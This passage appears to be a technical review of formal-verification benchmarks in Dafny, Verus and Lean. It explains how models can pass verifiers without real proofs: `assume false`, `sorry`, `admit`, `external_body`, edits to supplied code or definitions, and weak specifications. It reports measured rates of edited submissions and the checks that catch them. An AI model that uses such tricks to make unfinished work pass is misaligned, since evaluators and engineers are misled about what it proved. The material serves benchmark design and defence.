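Missing definitions can make a task unsolvable. In the Lean version of BigNum, 49 of the 62 files have a `sorry` in place of at least one definition in the preamble. If the function that converts binary digits into a number has no definition, for example, there is no way to prove in Lean that the digits of a sum represent the right number. The model cannot supply the definition because the prompt forbids changes to the preamble. Some of the 49 tasks may still be solvable if their theorems do not depend on the missing part. The nine models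 together solved eight of the 62 tasks, but the other 54 should not all be counted as failures of the models.

A translator can also replace a missing definition with a meaningless one. One Dafny specification, for a problem about a grid, uses a function that splits text into lines but never defines it. In the Verus translation, this function returns the word "dummy" for every input, and the condition for valid input has become `true`. The file's definitions are complete, but they no longer describe the original problem. Although the judge is supposed to catch such replacements, the quality check found default values in 36 of the 677 APPS tasks in Dafny and in four of the 536 in Verus.

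Bounded integers can make a translated task impossible. Suppose a Dafny method must return the exact sum of two integers. If a translator gives the Verus version 32-bit inputs and a 32-bit result, with no precondition that limits the inputs, no program can always return the right answer, because some sums don't fit in 32 bits. The translator has to add a precondition or choose a larger result type, and either change alters the task.

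A user of the Ada programming language forum reports a case of this kind in *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*. The user had translated tasks from the vericoding benchmark into SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal verification. One task is to compute the running products of a list of numbers. By the user's count, eight of nine models solve it in Dafny and none solve it in Verus or Lean. The user attributes the difference to bounded integers.

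The details do not fully support this explanation. In the SPARK version, which the same user describes in *Proving a cumulative-product loop with a bounded result type*, the list has at most 14 numbers between −4 and 4, so no product can exceed 4¹⁴, the largest value the result type allows. The verifier, gnatprove, rejected the program because it could not prove that 4ᵏ⁺¹ equals 4ᵏ × 4 when k is a variable. Another forum member suggested replacing the powers with a table of their values, and the user later confirmed that this worked. The bounded task was therefore harder but solvable. Bounded integers also do not obviously explain the Lean result, since Lean's standard `Int` type is unbounded and Bursuc and colleagues use it in their printed Lean example. They do name overflow as a probable reason for lower scores in Verus.

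The same forum post reports four tasks with contradictory postconditions and one that a fixed preamble makes unprovable, but it does not identify them. In an earlier post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, the user had announced 26 translated tasks with reference solutions that all passed gnatprove. A task with contradictory postconditions cannot have such a solution, so either the four are not among the 26 or the earlier claim was wrong. Until someone can inspect the five tasks, these reports are a reason to test a benchmark's tasks but weak evidence of how many are defective.

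The most reliable way to show that a task can be solved is to write a reference solution that the verifier accepts. The forum user recommends supplying one for every task, and running the verifier on the known answer whenever models repeatedly fail. If the verifier rejects that answer, the models are not the cause of the failures. Finding one valid input for which no output meets the postconditions proves that a task has no solution.

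Reviewing a specification takes less work than writing a verified program for it. A review can find a specification that describes the wrong problem, but only a verified program shows that the specification can be met. Breen and colleagues used a model to help write the 250 specifications in their Dafny benchmark, then reviewed them by hand and removed or revised inconsistent ones. They also used a language-model judge to compare the specifications with the original problem statements. It flagged 14 (5.6%) as mismatches, which they corrected before release.

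Successful runs later provide some of these programs. Between them, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and, excluding FVAPPS, 27% of the Lean tasks. For the remaining tasks, many of them in Lean, it is unclear from the runs alone whether the problem is hard or impossible.

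## Unproved assumptions, a loophole in both formats

A submitted file can pass the verifier by assuming what it should prove, even when the task has no solution. Dafny, Verus and Lean all have constructs that allow this, and a model can use them on any task that is hard for it. The verifier doesn't count them as errors, so a benchmark in either format needs its own check for them.

### Why the verifier still reports success

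Verified software depends on unverified hardware and libraries. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) explain in *TLA-Verus* that escape hatches let a programmer state facts about these without proving them. For example, a programmer can declare what an operating-system call returns, and Verus relies on that declaration when it checks the code that makes the call. Escape hatches also let a programmer assume a difficult proof step, check whether the rest of the proof works, and prove the step later.

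A proof that uses an escape hatch shows that the program meets its specification, provided that the assumed facts are true. If one of them is false, the proof gives no assurance that the program is correct. Verus reports "0 errors" in either case, as it does for a complete proof, because the programmer told it to accept those facts.

Loughridge and colleagues demonstrate this with `BinarySearch`. In one of their examples of cheating, the two invariants are missing, as in the version that fails with two errors, but the body begins with an extra line:

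```
assume false;
```

Everything after this line follows from a false statement, so both errors disappear. In the other example, the attribute `{:verify false}` between the word `method` and the method's name makes Dafny skip the proof of that method. For both files Dafny prints "3 verified, 0 errors", as it does for the genuine solution with both invariants. DafnyBench counts both files as failures because its definition of success rules out `assume false` and `{:verify false}`.

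The table lists the main documented constructs and a check that rejects each one.

| Language | Construct | What the verifier accepts without proof | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume` | the stated fact | search for `assume` in the model's text |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | the method that carries the attribute | DafnyBench's success rule, or a comparison of signatures |
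| Dafny | `{:axiom}` | an assumption or a lemma that the author marks as deliberately unproved | search for the attribute in the model's text |
| Verus | `assume` | the stated fact | comparison with the task file |
| Verus | `admit` | whatever remains to be proved at that point | comparison with the task file |
| Verus | `external_body` | a function's postconditions, whatever its body does | comparison with the task file |
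| Verus | `axiom` | a lemma with no proof | comparison with the task file |
| Lean | `sorry` | a missing proof or implementation (with a warning) | search of the model's text, or a list of the axioms used |
| Lean | `axiom` | the stated fact | search of the model's text, or a list of the axioms used |

Bursuc and colleagues name several more in their prompts. For Lean, these include `unsafe`, unchecked type conversions and `@[extern]`, which connects a definition to code written in another language. For Verus, these include `unimplemented!()`, a Rust macro that stands in for missing code.

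### Where an assumption can enter

In a DafnyBench task, the only legitimate additions are assertions and loop invariants, so a benchmark builder can reject everything else instead of trying to list every forbidden addition. This rule would exclude `assume`, which is neither an assertion nor an invariant, and `{:verify false}`, which changes a line that the benchmark supplied. The check must also look inside each assertion, because Dafny allows an assertion to have attributes and its own proof.

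DafnyBench's rule instead forbids two specific constructs. Read literally, it covers `assume false` but not an `assume` of some other unproved fact, such as one at the end of `BinarySearch` stating that `x` is absent. That assumption would also remove the postcondition error. A benchmark builder can reject every new `assume` without losing any honest solution, because a finished proof does not need one.

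Some hint-completion tasks need lemmas, as many of the system proofs in VeruSAGE-Bench do, so the model must also be allowed to add new declarations. It can then declare a lemma without proving it. Specification-to-code tasks always have this problem, because they include a slot for the model's own helper functions and lemmas.

In the CLEVER task about a sequence where each number is the sum of the previous four, GPT-5 proved a lemma about its helper function. If it had declared that lemma as an `axiom` instead, Lean would still have accepted the final theorem, although most of the proof would be missing. That lemma is true, but an unproved lemma can also have `false` as its conclusion, and calling such a lemma once is enough to prove any statement.

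In hint completion, accepting a proof that rests on an unproved assumption overstates the model's ability but does not make the program wrong, because the supplied program originally passed the verifier with its author's hints. In a specification-to-code task, the same assumption can let a wrong program pass the verifier. For example, a version of `BinarySearch` that always returns 0 would pass if its body began with `assume false`.

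The placeholders in the vericoding task files let code pass the verifier without a proof. Inserting the model's text into the slots removes them, but the model can include the same constructs in its text.

Strelbytska and colleagues avoid the placeholder. They translate descriptions of distributed systems from TLA+, a specification language, into Verus. In each task, the model has to prove one property of a system by filling in an empty proof function. Until it does, a well-formed task file fails with exactly one error, for the missing proof, so unfilled tasks are rejected without an extra check. This works because only a proof is missing. When an implementation is missing too, the benchmark builder has to put something that compiles in its place.

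### What each safeguard misses

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt. Bursuc and colleagues state twice in their Dafny prompt that `assume` and `{:axiom}` are forbidden. Their Lean prompt allows `sorry` in early attempts but not in the last one, so it includes the attempt number to let the model plan for this. Because a model may not follow these instructions, the script also screens every attempt.

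The DafnyBench prompts do not mention the ban. Loughridge and colleagues ask for "loop invariants, assert statements, etc.", and a model that adds `assume false` breaks a rule it was never given. Dafny then reports no errors, so its output cannot reveal the mistake. A benchmark should state the ban in the prompt and, when a submission breaks it, return a message that explains the violation. Bursuc and colleagues do both, sending the screening errors back to the model with the verifier's errors.

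Their screening is a search for known patterns in the model's text, with separate tests for each language. They based the patterns on documented ways around the verifier and on strategies they had seen models use in their experiments. Such a search is simple and fast, but the choice of pattern creates errors in both directions:

- A narrow pattern misses variants. A search for the exact text `assume false` does not match `assume {:axiom} false`, which is the placeholder in the benchmark's own Dafny files.
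- A broad pattern rejects honest work. A search for `admit` anywhere in a file also matches a comment or a function called `admit_patient`.
- Neither finds a construct that is missing from the list. The Verus prompt, for example, does not name `external_body`.

Bursuc and colleagues screen only the blocks that the model wrote. Searching the completed file would reject every solution to the 49 Lean BigNum tasks that have a `sorry` in their fixed preamble.

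Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas, including the one behind `sorry`. It therefore finds an unproved helper lemma regardless of the surrounding text. On the BigNum tasks with an undefined function, however, even a legitimate proof may show a dependence on `sorry`, because the theorem itself refers to that function. Bursuc and colleagues also point out that the proof checker can be set to reject proofs that use `sorry` or `assume(false)`.

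Comparing parsed programs is more precise than searching for words because it works on the structure of the program. Strelbytska and colleagues start from lynette, a tool from *AutoVerus* that checks whether the model has changed the supplied program or its specification. Lynette is designed to ignore the contents of proofs so that the model can prove its lemmas in any way. It therefore also accepts a proof that consists only of `admit()`.

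They therefore added a second check for trust markers, their term for constructs such as `admit` and `external_body`. It ignores comments and rejects any trust marker that appears in the submission but not in the task. Their examples include an `admit` imported under another name, which a search for direct calls to `admit` would miss, and an `assume` inside a macro, a named piece of code that the compiler expands.

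Comparing the submission with the task allows for legitimate assumptions that the task already contains. A blanket ban on axioms in the completed file would fail every MINIF2F-DAFNY problem that uses the benchmark's own axioms about logarithms. The comparison should cover each occurrence separately, so that if a task contains one legitimate `external_body` function, the check still rejects a second one that the model adds.

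A builder would also have to adapt the rule before applying it to the vericoding files. If a task file already contains `assume(false)` as a placeholder, a leftover `assume(false)` in the submission would not count as new. The comparison therefore has to ignore the original contents of the slots and treat only the fixed text as part of the task.

Even a careful parsed comparison depends on its list of trust markers, which must match the verifier's version. Strelbytska and colleagues use one Verus release for all their tests because the accepted syntax changes between releases. A parsed comparison also cannot detect a false assumption that the benchmark's author put in the task.

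Some proofs establish nothing even though they contain no trust marker. A postcondition describes the result when a function returns, so a function that loops forever satisfies any postcondition unless the verifier also requires a proof of termination. An infinite loop is ordinary code, so a list of forbidden words won't catch it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which presents the VeruSyn pipeline for generating Verus training data, has a policy against infinite loops alongside its policies on specifications and extra assumptions.

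If the model is an agent that can run commands, it must also be prevented from tampering with the check. Strelbytska and colleagues' proof-search system runs the proof-writing agent, the reviewing agent and the checking scripts under three separate Unix accounts. Only the scripts' account can add a proof to the accepted version, so the proof-writing agent cannot approve its own work.

### How often models use escape hatches

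Published figures are sparse. Loughridge and colleagues do not report how many submissions failed because of `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, and Bursuc and colleagues do not report how many attempts their screening rejected. Bursuc and colleagues did inspect five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source, and found no cheating beyond what the screening had caught.

With 25 combinations of language and source, that is at most 125 files. If they were a simple random sample, finding no cases among 125 files would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. This limit is only a rough guide, because the same number of files came from small and large sources.

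Strelbytska and colleagues sorted 1,989 failed samples by the reason the last attempt failed, with no separate category for trust markers. The closest category contains proofs that Verus accepted but the checks rejected because the model had edited the task's code or specification. It makes up 5% of the failures on Verus-Bench and at most 1% on their own tasks. The categories together account for nearly all failures, so final attempts that failed because of a new trust marker were either rare or included in those figures. The figures exclude attempts that the model later corrected.

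Even a low rate matters if the benchmark counts a task as solved when any one of many attempts passes. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports results from up to 600 outputs per task, on the grounds that Verus can recognise a correct proof without false positives. That holds only if another check removes proofs with added assumptions. Suppose a model uses an escape hatch in one output out of 1,000, independently each time, and nobody checks for it. The probability that at least one of K outputs passes this way is

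P = 1 − 0.999ᴷ

This is 0.1% for one output and about 1% for ten. For 600 it is 45%, so a benchmark without a check would count as solved almost half of the tasks the model cannot solve.

The same error can spread through training data. VeruSyn keeps programs that pass Verus and uses them to train the next model. If programs with unproved assumptions stayed in the training data, the next model would learn to write such assumptions.

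## Edits to the supplied program in hint completion

A model can also pass verification without unproved assumptions by changing the program it is only supposed to annotate. The proof may then be complete, but it applies to a different program from the one supplied.

### Why the model returns the whole file

Hints can go in many places in a program, and DafnyBench does not mark where they belong. A model that returned only its hints would also have to specify the position of each one. Banerjee and colleagues explain that this is difficult when a program has several loops, nested loops, or assertions at various points. DafnyBench and the earlier Clover benchmark therefore require the complete program.

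Hints are a small part of a typical DafnyBench program, so the model writes about seven characters for every character of hint. It can alter any of the text it copies. Some changes may be copying mistakes and others may make the proof easier, but the verifier's report looks the same in both cases.

Copying also limits the length of the programs a model can complete. Loughridge and colleagues capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Their longest program has 28,736 characters, or roughly 7,000 tokens at four characters each, so a model could not return it in full even if it could generate every hint.

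### What the prompt forbids and what the rule checks

The DafnyBench prompt requires exactly the same signature, preconditions and postconditions, and adds "Do not ever modify the given lines." The success rule is narrower: the program only has to verify, avoid two banned ways of bypassing verification, and preserve the `requires` and `ensures` statements. The rule does not mention the implementation, the signature or the definitions that the specification uses, so a model can change these against the prompt's instructions and still meet the rule.

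How well a benchmark enforces even this narrow rule depends on its checking code. Banerjee and colleagues describe DafnyBench's checkers as ad hoc and say they miss corner cases. Loughridge and colleagues released their evaluation scripts with the benchmark, and anyone who reuses them should first check which parts of the two programs they compare.

Two invented submissions show how a simple text search for the original lines can fail:

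- The model puts the `ensures` lines inside a comment. The search still finds them, but Dafny ignores them, so the method no longer has any postconditions to prove.
- The model keeps every original line and adds `requires false`. No caller can meet this precondition, so Dafny accepts the method whatever its body does.

A check therefore has to look for additions as well as deletions, and it has to distinguish code from comments.

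### A different start value

Banerjee and colleagues show an edit that does not change the `requires` and `ensures` lines. The program rearranges part of an array `X` by moving elements no larger than `p` towards the front. The comments in this listing were added.

```
b := a + 1;            // the model changed this line to b := a
while (b < n)
                       // the invariants belong here
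{
  if (X[b] <= p) {     // this element should move forward
    var t := X[b];     // swap it with the element at position a
    X[b] := X[a];
    X[a] := t;
    a := a + 1;
  }
  b := b + 1;
}
```

The edited program and the original need different invariants:

```
// edited program, b starts at a
invariant a <= b <= n

// original program, b starts at a + 1
invariant 0 <= a < b <= n + 1
invariant b == n + 1 ==> a == n
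```

The difference comes from the case where `a` already equals `n` when the program reaches the loop. In the original program, `b` then starts at `n + 1`, so the simple invariant that `b` is at most `n` is false before the first pass. The correct solution is harder to find because it has to allow `b` to reach `n + 1` and record that this happens only when `a` equals `n`. In the edited program, `b` starts at `n` in this case, so the simple invariant holds. Each pass preserves it because the guard ensures that `b` is below `n` before the loop adds one.

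The edit may also change the result, depending on the code before the loop. If that code ensures that `X[a]` is larger than `p`, the edited loop makes one extra comparison, moves nothing, and then continues as the original does. Otherwise the results can differ. For example, given the array 3, 5, 1, 4 with `a` = 0, `n` = 4 and `p` = 3, the original loop produces 1, 5, 3, 4 and leaves `a` at 1, while the edited loop produces 3, 1, 5, 4 and leaves `a` at 2.

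A benchmark should reject edits to the supplied program, whether or not they change its results. An engineer who wants a proof of existing code needs it for the code that will run. Deciding whether two programs always give the same result can also be as hard as the original proof, while checking that the program's text is unchanged is much easier.

### Changing a definition behind an unchanged line

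Unchanged `requires` and `ensures` lines do not guarantee an unchanged specification either, because they may call definitions elsewhere in the file. The precondition of `BinarySearch` is `requires sorted(a)`. A model could leave that line alone and rewrite the function:

```
function sorted(a: array<int>): bool
  reads a
{
  false        // originally: each element is at most as large as any later one
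}
```

The precondition is now equivalent to `false`, so both errors in the stripped program disappear without any invariants. This has the same effect as adding `assume false`, but a search for constructs like `assume` would not detect it.

Editing a definition used in a postcondition can weaken the postcondition. If the postcondition is a call to a function that now always returns `true`, it holds whatever the method does.

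Real systems depend heavily on such definitions. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* gives an example from IronKV, a key-value store verified with Verus. Its `remove` function deletes the element at position `i` from a list. The specification calls `valid`, which requires the list to be sorted and have no duplicates, and `view`, which converts the stored list into a mathematical sequence. If a model rewrote `view` to return an empty sequence, the precondition that `i` is less than the sequence's length would become `i < 0`. No unsigned integer satisfies that, so Verus would accept any proof of `remove`.

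Other code in the file sometimes exposes an edit that makes a precondition `false`. If another method calls `BinarySearch` or `remove`, the verifier must prove the precondition at the call, and it cannot prove `false`. But a benchmark program often contains no caller, so the benchmark's builder cannot rely on this check.

### The difference check, step by step

A difference check compares the submitted program, stripped of its hints, with the original. Banerjee and colleagues built one for their system, DafnyPro, using Dafny's own parser. Applied to the example above, it works as follows:

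1. It parses the submission, which turns the text into a tree of declarations, statements and expressions. Text that does not parse fails at once.
2. It extracts the hints that the model added, here the clause `invariant a <= b <= n`, and removes them from the program.
3. It compares what remains with the original program without hints. The first assignment is `b := a` in one and `b := a + 1` in the other, so it rejects the submission.

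The comparison covers the whole program, so it also detects a rewritten `sorted`, an extra `requires` clause or a changed type in a signature. It detects commented-out postconditions too, because the parser treats them as missing. If the check strips only assertions and invariants before comparing, an added `assume` remains and also counts as a difference.

The benchmark builder has to decide what the check may strip from a submission. Banerjee and colleagues count both invariants and ranking functions as annotations. Ranking functions are the expressions in `decreases` clauses, which DafnyBench leaves in its task files. Letting the model change them is mostly harmless because Dafny still has to prove termination from whatever the model writes, unless the model writes `decreases *`, which tells Dafny not to require termination. The builder also has to decide whether the check may strip helper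 lemmas, since a check that removes only assertions and invariants rejects every submission with a new lemma, including legitimate ones.

DafnyPro runs the check before the verifier, so it spends no solver time on altered programs. In the published pseudocode, the loop returns to the model after a rejected submission without adding it to the list of earlier attempts or counting it towards the limit of ten. On a literal reading, the model gets no explanation of what it did wrong and could keep editing the program without ever reaching the limit. An implementation should count these attempts and return a message naming the altered line.

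Banerjee and colleagues claim that undetected edits led earlier work to overestimate its success rates, but they give no figure for the effect. Their breakdown of DafnyPro's gains covers repaired task files, removal of unnecessary invariants, and proof advice, but not the difference check. They also make the claim while explaining why earlier rates were lower than theirs, although undetected edits would have made those rates higher.

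### How often edited programs pass

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, presents a system in which a language model writes a program that calls other models, and formal conditions restrict what each call may return. One of its test tasks is hint completion in Dafny, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplying the hints. The task uses 760 DafnyBench programs, with 50 used for training, which leaves roughly 700 for testing.

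They score each output in two ways, once for verification alone and once for verification with the program unchanged. They also report a violation rate, which is the share of all outputs that break this condition:

parse(y) ∧ noDiff(x, y)

Here x is the supplied program and y is the model's output. The first part requires y to be valid Dafny, and the second requires y to match x under DafnyPro's check, which ignores annotations.

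| Method on DafnyBench | Verified | Verified and unchanged | Difference (points) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 71.1% | 68.7% | 2.4 | 10.3% |
| DafnyBench baseline | 84.0% | 81.6% | 2.4 | 8.2% |
| SEVerA without constraints | 84.8% | 79.2% | 5.6 | 7.9% |
| SEVerA | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.0 | 0.0% |

The 10.3% violation rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone overstates how much edits inflate its score, because the rate counts every output that fails to parse or contains an edit, including those that the verifier rejects. Only edited programs that pass the verifier raise the score, and they make up 2.4% of outputs, or about 17 programs. The other 7.9% already count as failures.

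The paper blurs this distinction when it discusses HumanEvalDafny, a set of Dafny programs based on the HumanEval problems. Violations make up 8.1% of outputs, but the verification rate falls only 3.1 points, from 76.8% to 73.7%, when the program must stay unchanged. The remaining violations had already failed verification, yet the paper describes the full 8.1% as undetectable by a metric that checks only verification.

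Rejecting solutions that edit the program can change a ranking even when it lowers scores by only a few points. SEVerA without constraints beats the DafnyBench baseline by 84.8% to 84.0% on verification alone, but loses by 79.2% to 81.6% when the program must also stay unchanged. The ranking also reverses on HumanEvalDafny, where SEVerA leads by 88.9% to 87.9% on verification alone but trails by 84.8% to 86.9% under the stricter test. On DafnyBench, unconstrained SEVerA has the lowest violation rate of the three methods without a guarantee, but its verification score is more inflated than the baseline's because a much larger share of its violations pass the verifier.

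SEVerA's own rate of zero follows from its design. The system asks the model for up to five answers and returns the first that meets the condition. When it rejects an answer, it tells the model which parts of the condition the answer failed. If all five fail, it returns the supplied program with nothing added, which trivially matches itself. The system therefore never returns an edited program, although the model inside it may still produce them.

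The constraint also coincides with a rise in honest successes, from 79.2% to 89.1%. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the rise to making the constraint visible while the system designs its program. Retries after rejected edits may also contribute. The full system takes 25.6 seconds per program, compared with 10.3 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone.

These figures cannot be used to correct the scores that Loughridge and colleagues published in 2024, because they concern a newer model and compare scores that require an unchanged program with scores that require only verification. The DafnyBench rule should already exclude edits to `requires` and `ensures`. The figures suggest that a builder who skips the difference check should expect an error of a few percentage points, which is enough to matter when two systems have similar scores.

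### The same comparison in Verus

For Verus, lynette, the tool from AutoVerus, makes this comparison. As Strelbytska and colleagues describe it, lynette parses both files, removes the proof annotations, and requires the following to be identical:

- function signatures
- `requires` and `ensures` clauses
- the bodies of `spec` functions, which hold the definitions that specifications use
- the bodies of executable functions

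The third item protects definitions such as `valid` and `view` in IronKV. A model cannot rewrite `view` to make the sequence used in the precondition of `remove` empty, because lynette compares both the body of `view` and the lines that call it with the supplied program.

Lynette allows a submission to add proof functions and `spec` functions but not to delete anything. A new `spec` function cannot change the task, since every existing definition and condition must stay the same. Lynette is therefore a better model than a strict hints-only comparison for a Dafny benchmark meant to permit lemmas. It still needs a second check for escape hatches inside proofs, as the section on unproved assumptions explained.

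### Why slots help, and what they would cost for hints

In specification-to-code tasks, the model's text goes in a known place. The benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues inserts that text into its own copy of the file, so the model cannot change a postcondition or the definitions that the postcondition uses. The model also writes the implementation, so there is no supplied code to protect.

Text in a slot can still affect the rest of the file. A block could open a comment that hides the specification, as described earlier, or close the current function and start another declaration. Lean lets users define new notation, so text in a slot before the specification could change how Lean reads the lines after it. A builder can screen for these cases or parse the completed file and check that the fixed parts kept their structure.

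Slots also work well when a benchmark needs only one proof. In Strelbytska and colleagues' tasks, the model returns only the body of the empty proof function, and the evaluation program puts the rest of the file back. Tasks in one of their two translations average 47,379 characters, or about 22,000 tokens at their estimate of 2.14 characters per token. Returning the whole file would take that many tokens for each answer, and a sample can involve ten answers.

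They also ran Verus-Bench, where tasks average 619 characters and the model returns the whole file. Copying a task that short adds little output, but the evaluation then depends on the difference check to catch changes to the task.

Slots are harder to use for hints. An invariant slot after each loop guard would reveal little, but assertions can go almost anywhere. `BinarySearch` would need 13 assertion slots to cover every reachable position, one before each of its ten statements and one at the end of each of the three blocks that can finish normally. The invariant slot brings the total to 14, and the original solution uses one of them. Longer programs would need far more, and the model would have to match each block of text to the right slot.

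A benchmark builder could let the model insert hints only in the slots where the original author placed them. This makes the answer short but reveals where the hints belong, which Loughridge and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also excludes valid proofs that need an assertion somewhere else.

A benchmark could also let the model return the whole file and then use only its hints. DafnyPro's parser already extracts them, so the benchmark could insert them into its own copy of the program and verify that. A harmless copying mistake would then no longer cause a correct answer to be rejected. In the array example, the benchmark would put the invariant `a <= b <= n` back into the program that starts with `b := a + 1`, and Dafny would reject it if `a` can equal `n` at that point. It is hard to decide where a hint belongs when the model has added, removed or reordered the surrounding statements. Rejecting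 the submission is simpler in those cases, and the difference check already identifies them.

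## Weak specifications and copied definitions when the model writes the code

A slot prevents edits to the specification, but it doesn't add conditions that the specification lacks. For example, the postconditions of `BinarySearch` allow a result of -2. This gap does little harm in hint completion, because the supplied code never returns -2. When the model writes the code, the same gap lets a useless program count as a success.

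### A binary search that always returns -2

Loughridge and colleagues do not discuss this gap, and the example and derivation below do not come from their paper. Suppose a model receives their specification of `BinarySearch` unchanged and writes this body:

```
{
  return -2;
}
```

Dafny has to prove both postconditions for an `index` of -2:

1. Postcondition 1 requires `a[index]` to equal `x`, but only if `0 <= index < a.Length`. Since -2 is less than 0, this condition is false for every array, and an implication with a false condition is true.
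2. Postcondition 2 requires `x` to be absent from the array, but only if `index == -1`. Since -2 is not -1, this implication is true as well.
3. The body has no loop and never reads the array, so there is nothing else to prove. It needs no hints and makes no use of the precondition.

The program passes for every array and every `x`, yet it never searches for anything. The specification restricts the result only when it is a valid position or -1, and any other integer is acceptable. One more postcondition closes the gap:

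```
  ensures -1 <= index < a.Length
```

In hint completion, the supplied code returns `mid` or -1 whether or not this line is present. The line also would not make the task harder, because the two original invariants already keep `mid` inside the array.

Other gaps do make the proof easier. Without postcondition 2, for example, the model would no longer need the invariant that `x` is absent from the excluded stretches, only that `low` and `high` stay within bounds. The search would still work, but the proof would no longer show that -1 means "not found". In a specification-to-code task, the same omission would allow a body that always returns -1.

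Gaps of this kind also occur in large verified systems. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that detects repeated requests, the faulty system still passed verification.

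### An empty list that passes as sorted

Bursuc and colleagues print a case in which a model exploited such a gap. Task LC0033 comes from the Lean benchmark CLEVER and is meant to sort a list of integers and remove duplicates. The model's implementation returns the empty list for every input. The specification requires this of the result for an input list `l`:

```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)   -- elements and duplicates
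∧ List.Sorted Int.le result                      -- ascending order
```

The symbol `↔` means that the two sides are either both true or both false, and `result.count x` is the number of times `x` occurs in the result. If the result is empty, the left side is false for every `x` because the list contains nothing, and the right side is false because every count is 0 and the condition requires 1. The two sides therefore always agree, and an empty list counts as sorted, so an empty result satisfies the whole specification.

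Other wrong answers pass besides the empty list. If a number is missing from the result, its count is 0 and both sides are false, even if the number is in `l`. The specification therefore doesn't require the result to keep any element of the input, and it accepts any ascending selection of distinct elements from `l`. The expected output of one test in the task file is the six numbers 0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 123. For that test's input, the specification accepts 2⁶ = 64 different lists, only one of which is correct.

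The mistake is the position of the count condition. Moving it out of the equivalence repairs the specification:

```
(∀ x, (x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧ result.count x ≤ 1)
```

The result must now contain exactly the numbers in `l`, each once. The test in the file would also have ruled out the empty list, but Lean does not run it because it is only a comment.

If the task had supplied a correct sorting function and required only the proof, the flaw would have removed the need to prove that the function keeps every number. The model would still have had to prove that the output is in ascending order, has no duplicates and contains only numbers from the input.

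### Calling the answer from the specification

A specification can also cause trouble when its postcondition contains a complete method for computing the answer, because a model can reuse that method in its implementation. Task DA0043, in the Dafny part of the vericoding benchmark, is to count the multiples of `k` between `a` and `b`. Its postcondition uses a function that already does this. Bursuc and colleagues print the task without a solution. The outline below shortens the task's definitions and adds a line that a model could write as the whole implementation.

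```
FloorDiv(a, b)                      // meant to be a / b, rounded down
    when a is 0 or more:   a / b
    when a is negative:    (a - b + 1) / b

CountDivisiblesInRange(k, a, b)     // k is positive, a is at most b
    FloorDiv(b, k) - FloorDiv(a - 1, k)

Postcondition in the task:
    result == CountDivisiblesInRange(k, a, b)

Possible implementation:
    result := CountDivisiblesInRange(k, a, b);
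```

In Dafny 4, executable code can call a plain `function`, so this implementation is legal. The call immediately satisfies the postcondition, so the model does not have to work out how to count multiples. The task's only other postcondition is that the count is never negative, which may need a short lemma about division.

Copying a definition also copies its errors, and `FloorDiv` has one. Its formula for negative numbers is a standard correction for languages whose division rounds towards zero. Dafny's division already rounds down when the divisor is positive, so `FloorDiv` sometimes gives a result that is one too low. Suppose `k` is 2 and both `a` and `b` are -1. The only number in the range is odd, so the right answer is 0. `FloorDiv(-1, 2)` is -1, but `FloorDiv(-2, 2)` is -2 when it should be -1. The specification therefore requires an answer of 1, so a program that counts correctly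 fails verification and one that calls `FloorDiv` passes.

The BigNum task of adding two binary numbers has a partial defence against code that reuses the specification. Its postcondition uses a function, `str2int`, that converts a list of binary digits into an ordinary number. Bursuc and colleagues declare it as a `ghost function`, so the implementation cannot call it. Otherwise, the model could write code that converts both inputs to numbers, lets Dafny add them, and converts the sum back, avoiding the digit-by-digit addition that is the purpose of the exercise.

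Marking a definition as ghost stops the implementation from calling it, but a model can still copy its body into an ordinary function with a new name in the helper slot, then prove that the two functions agree. Bursuc and colleagues describe ghost functions as only a partial remedy. They use ghost functions in Dafny and Verus, but the Lean version of the task declares `str2int` as an ordinary definition, which the implementation can call.

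Some postconditions leave nothing to hide. Loughridge and colleagues print `Triple`, from the Clover benchmark:

```
method Triple(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 3 * x
{
  r := x * 3;
}
```

Here the specification is fine, because there is hardly any other way to say what the method should do. But the task is nearly trivial in either format. Dafny can verify the supplied code without hints, and a model asked to write the code only has to turn the postcondition into an assignment.

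A better defence, where the problem allows it, is a definition that specifies the right answer without computing it. In one CLEVER task, each number in a sequence is the sum of the previous four. The task defines the sequence as a relation between positions and numbers, using four starting values and a rule for the next number. Lean can check a proof that a pair belongs to the relation, but code cannot call the relation to get a number, so GPT-5 had to write its own function.

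### Whether the specification writer is responsible

Bursuc and colleagues do not treat such solutions as cheating. They expect models to reuse parts of the specification and conclude that "the onus is on spec writers to create good specs". They also count tasks with weak or badly translated specifications as valid, though different from the ones they intended.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the model cheated. A model that writes code returning -2 has met every condition in the file, unlike one that adds an `assume`. The prompt may also give no indication of what the author wanted, because the main experiments leave out the plain-language descriptions. A method name can be a clue, as with `BinarySearch`, but a name like `solve` doesn't help.

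The answer is less convincing as a defence of the score. Readers take a success rate as evidence that a model can write verified programs for the listed problems, but a program that returns an empty list doesn't show that the model can write a sorting program. The benchmark's builders and the language models they used wrote or translated many of the specifications, so the duty placed on specification writers falls largely on the builders. Even careful sources need checking, because LC0033 comes from CLEVER, which Bursuc and colleagues cite as an example of good specifications.

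Adding a description to the prompt would tell the model what the author meant. Bursuc and colleagues tried this with the VERINA tasks and found no significant improvement in the success rate. But a trivial program counts as a success just as a useful one does, so the experiment could not show whether the descriptions led to better programs.

### How many successes rest on poor specifications

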